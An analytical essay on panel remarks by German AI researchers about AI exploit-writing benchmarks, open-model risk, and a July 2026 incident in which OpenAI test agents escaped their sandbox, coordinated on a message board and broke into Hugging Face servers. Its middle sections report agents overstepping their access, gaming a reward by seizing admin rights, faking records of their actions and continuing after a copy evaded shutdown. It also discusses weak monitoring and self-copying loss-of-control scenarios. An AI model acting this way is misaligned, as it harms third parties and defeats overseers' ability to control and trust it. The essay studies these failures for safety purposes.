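Thorsten Holz, scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, had helped to build a test of this ability. Finding a flaw in a program is one skill. Writing an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program run an attacker's code, is another. In Holz's test an agent receives a program and an input that crashes it, and has up to six hours to write a working exploit without help. There are just over 900 tasks. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs and 193 the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The rest involve V8, the part of the Chrome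 browser that runs JavaScript. A person might need days or weeks for one flaw in a browser or kernel. *ExploitGym* (2026) gives the number of tasks each model solved:

| Model | All tasks | Ordinary programs | Browser | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
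| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Holz's team had no direct access to the two strongest models, so Anthropic and OpenAI ran the test and shared the results. When the researchers switched on the target systems' usual protections, the models solved fewer tasks but could still solve some.

A journalist asked how to tell a real danger from marketing. Geiping thought that one can really only tell afterwards, once many researchers and users have tried a model. In this case, though, he noted that the maintainers of Firefox, the video software FFmpeg and the download tool cURL had confirmed that the new models found real flaws in their code. He added that companies like to count generously. Holz put the number for Firefox at about 270, and Rieck cautioned that not every bug Mozilla reports is a security problem.

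Later results depended heavily on the target. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (September 2026), the best agent solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks but only 1 of 20 Windows tasks when it had no example to start from.

### How far behind open models are

Geiping supported limited release for closed models. How much time this gives the rest of the world depends partly on how soon an open model can match the closed one. In May, there was still a wide gap between open and closed models. Holz said that of the open models his team tried, only GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build any exploits, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7. The French company Mistral's model solved nothing.

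Holz expected open models to catch up in six months to a year. Geiping thought it might be more like four to six months, because the newer Chinese model Kimi 2.6 was already much better than GLM in some of his group's tests. However, *ExploitBench* (2026), a test on 41 flaws in V8, placed Kimi in its lowest group, along with GLM and a third open model, MiniMax. Mythos Preview took control of the program on 18 of the flaws, and no other model did so on any in the main test.

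He also gave a reason to distrust all such estimates, including his own. A model needs software that gives it tools, runs its code and feeds back the results. People build less of this software for open models, so there may be an "overhang", meaning that a model could already be capable of an attack that nobody has built the right tools for. A single well-designed program could then suddenly make the model much more dangerous, with no new training. If he is right, testing an open model at release may understate what people will later do with it, and its developers can't recall the copies.

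In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the best closed ones. Geiping's estimate had open models reaching the level of May's closed models between September and November, while Holz's gave them until May 2027. The general gap doesn't show which of them was right about exploits, since a model can be a few months behind in ordinary coding and further behind at exploits. The problem remains even if the gap holds steady, because whatever Mythos Preview could do in May still becomes available to everyone in time.

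### Should the strongest models be open?

Holz worried about control, because anyone can set up an open model and use it as they like. He expected that people would have to think about how to handle this better. Companies' safeguards do little to help, because users can leave them out, just as they can leave out a watermark.

Rieck objected to the idea that open models simply turn everyone into a hacker. Every company can use the same models to find and repair the flaws in its own software. He said the flaws exist whether or not a model finds them, and intelligence services may already know some of them. He wanted more pressure on software makers to use the newest technology, and less room for them to hide behind calls for regulation.

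This is a good answer for the long run but a weaker one for the first months, because an attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to find it, fix it and get users to install the fix. Rieck himself thought attackers had the advantage for now, though not a huge one, and Holz expected a difficult phase of one to three years. A temporary disadvantage for defenders is a reason to delay opening the strongest models, more than to keep them closed for good.

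Geiping did not say on the panel whether developers should hold back their strongest open models, but his remarks best fit the case for delaying release. He described a race in which each company might have to run the most expensive model on its own software for a few months, to be safe by the time everyone has that model. Under limited release, only companies that can get the model early and afford to run it can win that race.

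This led to his own main worry, which was about money. He suggested that in two years a website built by an AI system may be insecure simply because it was too cheap, if an attacker can use more computation to break it than the owner used to check it. He thought it would be a loss if only firms such as Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business could still make secure software, and small German companies had to buy it from the United States. When the moderator asked the panel how to prevent that dependence, Geiping offered no remedy. Holz called for Europe to build up its own expertise. Rieck doubted that this would work without far more money than European governments and companies seemed to expect.

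Limited release could make the concentration worse, since the partners a company selects for early access get a head start. Holz mentioned that the president of Germany's federal cybersecurity office had just called for wider access to the models. Rieck's argument is strongest for a small firm without early access, which can still run an open model on its own code. However, the firm would be checking its software with a weaker model than its best-equipped attackers might have.

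## Alignment, loss of control and regulation

The dispute over open models concerns people who use AI to attack, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into a company's computers although nobody had told them to. On 25 August, Geiping and two other German researchers answered journalists' questions about such cases at a press briefing, published as Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). The other two were Kristian Kersting, professor of machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI at the University of Hamburg. The transcript is machine-made and sometimes gives Geiping's name as "Galpin", so it is more reliable for his arguments than for his exact words.

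### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the test Holz had helped to build, to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had made the models less likely to refuse such work and had switched off the classifiers that normally block it, to measure the models' maximum capability.

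According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents left messages for one another on a shared internal service and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they expected to find material about the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the agents ran code on 41 servers, fully controlled at least one of them, and downloaded four private code repositories.

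Hugging Face reported the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI's security team did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

Hugging Face's investigators also ran into the missing-context problem that Geiping had described in May. Commercial models refused to analyse the record of the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The investigators instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This supports Rieck's argument that defenders need open models too.

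### Ability, monitoring and damage

Geiping stressed that the incident was related to the models' greater ability. He said models from six months earlier could not have worked on such a task long enough, but the new ones can search for weaknesses for days or weeks. The sandbox was too weak for the same reason, he said, because six months earlier nobody had asked whether a model could break out of it. He noted that developers can always test a model on computers with no internet connection.

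Lauscher thought that the risk comes from how people use a model, not from its ability alone, and that nobody would have given the first language models internet access, thousands of tools and a hacking task. Kersting compared the incident to a crash test in which the car drives through the wall and hits a spectator. He said everyone would then ask about the safety precautions rather than admire the car.

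OpenAI's findings support both sides. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and they were more likely to join in when OpenAI let them reason for longer. But when OpenAI later added ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Ability limited what the agents could do, and the setup had a large effect on whether they did it. Lauscher's point is more useful for a company that controls the setup, while Geiping's matters more for open-weight models, because whoever runs one chooses the setup.

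Geiping also said that OpenAI had done little monitoring because the incident took it by surprise. He said it could have read the agents' chains of thought or checked their actions, though he acknowledged the cost for a company that may have millions of agents running. In an account published a day later, OpenAI confirmed that its monitors did not run on these tests. The company says its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but that estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring.

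"Surprise" is too kind to OpenAI, however. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Geiping said that none of the cases of the previous two months had caused damage, although he believed the break-in was officially a crime. He concluded that the world was doing relatively well on safety. This is fair if damage means sabotage of something the public uses, since Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. But the company had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its own research. One of the outside investigators is much more pessimistic in *The Hugging Face attack surprised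 me*, calling the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. The agents were after a test score, and with the same access and a worse goal they could have done far more harm.

### Training that rewards results

Geiping traced the agents' behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers have used much more of it in the past two years. He said the resulting models are very good at solving problems but sometimes prioritise solving them over considering what is allowed. In his retelling of logs published by Britain's AI Security Institute, a model concluded that its target was probably a simulation, then noticed that the target looked like the real internet, but continued because it could score points.

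If a task has no honest solution and the grader checks only the final result, an honest attempt earns 0 and a successful cheat earns 1, so training makes cheating more likely. OpenAI found cases like this when it reviewed its training. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received the reward. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The agents then had similar reasons to cheat on many ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

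Geiping doesn't think developers can simply stop using reinforcement learning. The models' whole value lies in solving problems, and this training took them from being unable to do mathematics to doing it at university level. A model that can solve problems in any situation can also solve them where nobody wants it to, and he considers wanted and unwanted problem-solving hard to separate. OpenAI agrees that the distinction is difficult to make, since users often want a clever shortcut. It now plans to grade how a model completes a task as well as whether it does, and to reward models for stopping when a task is broken. If that works, the two kinds of problem-solving will be easier to separate than Geiping suggested.

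Kersting objected when Geiping said the models had been motivated to solve test tasks. He argued that motivation implies self-interest and in some sense self-awareness, and that nobody knows that models have either. He also complained that a company had lowered its safeguards and told its models to try to get out. OpenAI did lower its safeguards, but it says the task was to attack a given piece of software and did not include leaving the sandbox.

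Geiping was willing to drop the word and speak of instrumental goals, which are steps towards another goal. Getting onto the internet was a step towards solving the task. He thought the wording mattered little as long as it correctly described what the models do.

The day after the briefing, outsiders published evidence that tests his description. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research had sent three investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version made no such check. Geiping's term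 describes a long chain of steps towards a score, which explains the behaviour without assuming any self-awareness.

The term fits less well for agents that risked failing their own task to get information for the group. OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation began as a habit carried over from training in which agents are supposed to work together. Such a habit isn't self-interest either, so Kersting's objection to the word still applies. But a developer who expects each agent to pursue only its own task will miss this kind of behaviour.

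### Teaching values by example

Geiping described alignment as the attempt to make a model understand our intentions as we would ourselves. If a user tells it to solve a task without going online, it should not go online just because it finds a way to. He called this work very empirical. Developers train the model on many example situations, test it in many others, and hope that the behaviour carries over to new ones. He contrasted this with the science-fiction idea of a machine that obeys three fixed laws.

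He added that there is no single alignment, because people around the world hold different values. Lauscher said one practical consequence, shown in her research, is that safety filters make a disproportionate number of mistakes when a request mentions certain groups or uses certain languages. A system can then be very safe but of little use to the people whose requests it blocks.

A journalist asked whether it would be better to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Geiping said that researchers are trying this for biological weapons, but that knowledge of chemical weapons is hard to separate from the basic biology that medicine needs. A model with internet access can also look up what its training left out. Kersting replied that knowledge isn't enough to do harm, since a model with a pizza recipe still has no oven. This is true of a model by itself, but the model could give instructions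 to a person who already has the equipment.

The panel disagreed more sharply about whether developers can write values into a model in machine-readable form. Geiping said this idea rests on a misunderstanding of how neural networks work, because developers cannot enter a rule into one directly. Kersting answered that researchers do combine written rules with neural networks. His group has a system that checks the images in a dataset against people's written description of what counts as unsafe. Other methods dampen particular activity inside a network when it rises too far. Lauscher said researchers can also find a value in a model's internal states and adjust it, but that such methods are brittle and can have side effects.

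These methods can work, as Panfilov and colleagues found when they shifted a model's internal states, but none gives a model a rule it cannot break. A model can state a rule and still break it, as the July agents showed. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused, but METR counted 533 that were already active on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined it.

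### Models that judge other models

Companies use models to monitor agents, much as researchers use them to score attacks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the monitor and the model it oversees make the same mistakes. Geiping is one of the paper's nine authors and advised on the design of all the experiments.

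They first needed a measure of similarity. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. If they agree on 84% instead, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They are then both wrong on 12% of the questions rather than 4%, so one model misses the other's mistakes three times as often. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

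In the first experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because better models also resembled the judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

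In the second experiment, small models labeled training data for larger ones, across 12 pairings and 15 tasks. The larger model learned more when its mistakes differed from the smaller model's. Finally, the researchers compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Using a monitor from another developer therefore may not solve the problem.

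Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish causes. They also measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, a task very different from monitoring an agent for days. METR's investigation came closer to that situation. The investigators had so much material that they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search it for signs that agents had faked records of their own actions. It found such signs in about 7% of the transcripts but missed several other cases. The investigators attribute the misses mostly to the complexity of the fakes, so the misses are more a warning about automated monitors in general than proof that similarity was at fault.

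At the briefing, Geiping said that better monitoring and better systems could solve the problems seen in July. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI for a similar attitude, saying that the company wrongly thinks the problem is "mostly prosaic". Geiping's own paper partly supports this criticism, because it suggests that monitoring by models could become less reliable as the models improve. However, METR found that the agents showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought. Monitors can therefore read undisguised reasoning as long as models reason in writing, but latent reasoning would change that.

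### Losing a model

Asked what a loss of control would look like, Geiping said that a model with access to the internet and to the server it runs on might copy itself to a rented computer elsewhere, and its developers would then have lost it. He called this hypothetical, saying "we have not lost a model yet" (translated). He considered whether it would happen a question for the next year.

The July incident was less serious than that, as OpenAI described it the day after Geiping spoke. The agents used outside computers for storage and as relays, but OpenAI could still shut the models down. The company reported that it had shut down the research model's family by 23 July, but it then found another version still running, which it stopped on 29 July. This six-day delay suggests that a developer could struggle to notice an extra copy of its model.

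By a broader definition, OpenAI had already lost control, because for eleven days it did not know that its agents were back on the internet, and another company discovered what they were doing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day earlier OpenAI had described a different model that escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. METR had documented 44 incidents by May in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI now says that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for training and testing its strongest models with tools. Geiping's narrow definition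 lets people check whether loss of control has happened, but by the time it has, it may be too late to do much about it.

### Regulation

In the discussion's closing remarks, on how to balance regulation with freedom to experiment, Geiping compared AI with aviation, where safety measures work so well in the background that passengers hardly notice them. He would like AI systems to reach the same point, so that for the user "the system simply works" (translated).

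The aim is attractive, but aviation needed a good deal of compulsion to reach it. Authorities certify aircraft before they carry passengers, and independent bodies investigate accidents. In the July case, OpenAI invited the investigators, set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repair. METR took no payment and praised the company's openness. The result was much better than nothing, but it falls short of the independent testing that Lauscher called for at the briefing. Kersting wanted Germany to found an AI safety institute on the British model, which would be a step towards such testing.

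Geiping thought the balance was a more pressing question for the United States than for Germany, which has no very capable systems of its own. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress had already introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their strongest models if the government orders it. They would have to report only a short list of serious events, and only those that occur outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it, even though the bill's sponsors cite the break-in as an example.

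In his remark about Germany, he is right about where developers build the strongest models, but he understates what Germany and Europe can do and what they have at stake. Kersting said that his team could not yet release a language model because nobody knew who would bear which legal duties. European law also affects American companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI introduced watermarks this year because of it. Capable agents can also break into companies' computers in countries that don't build such agents.
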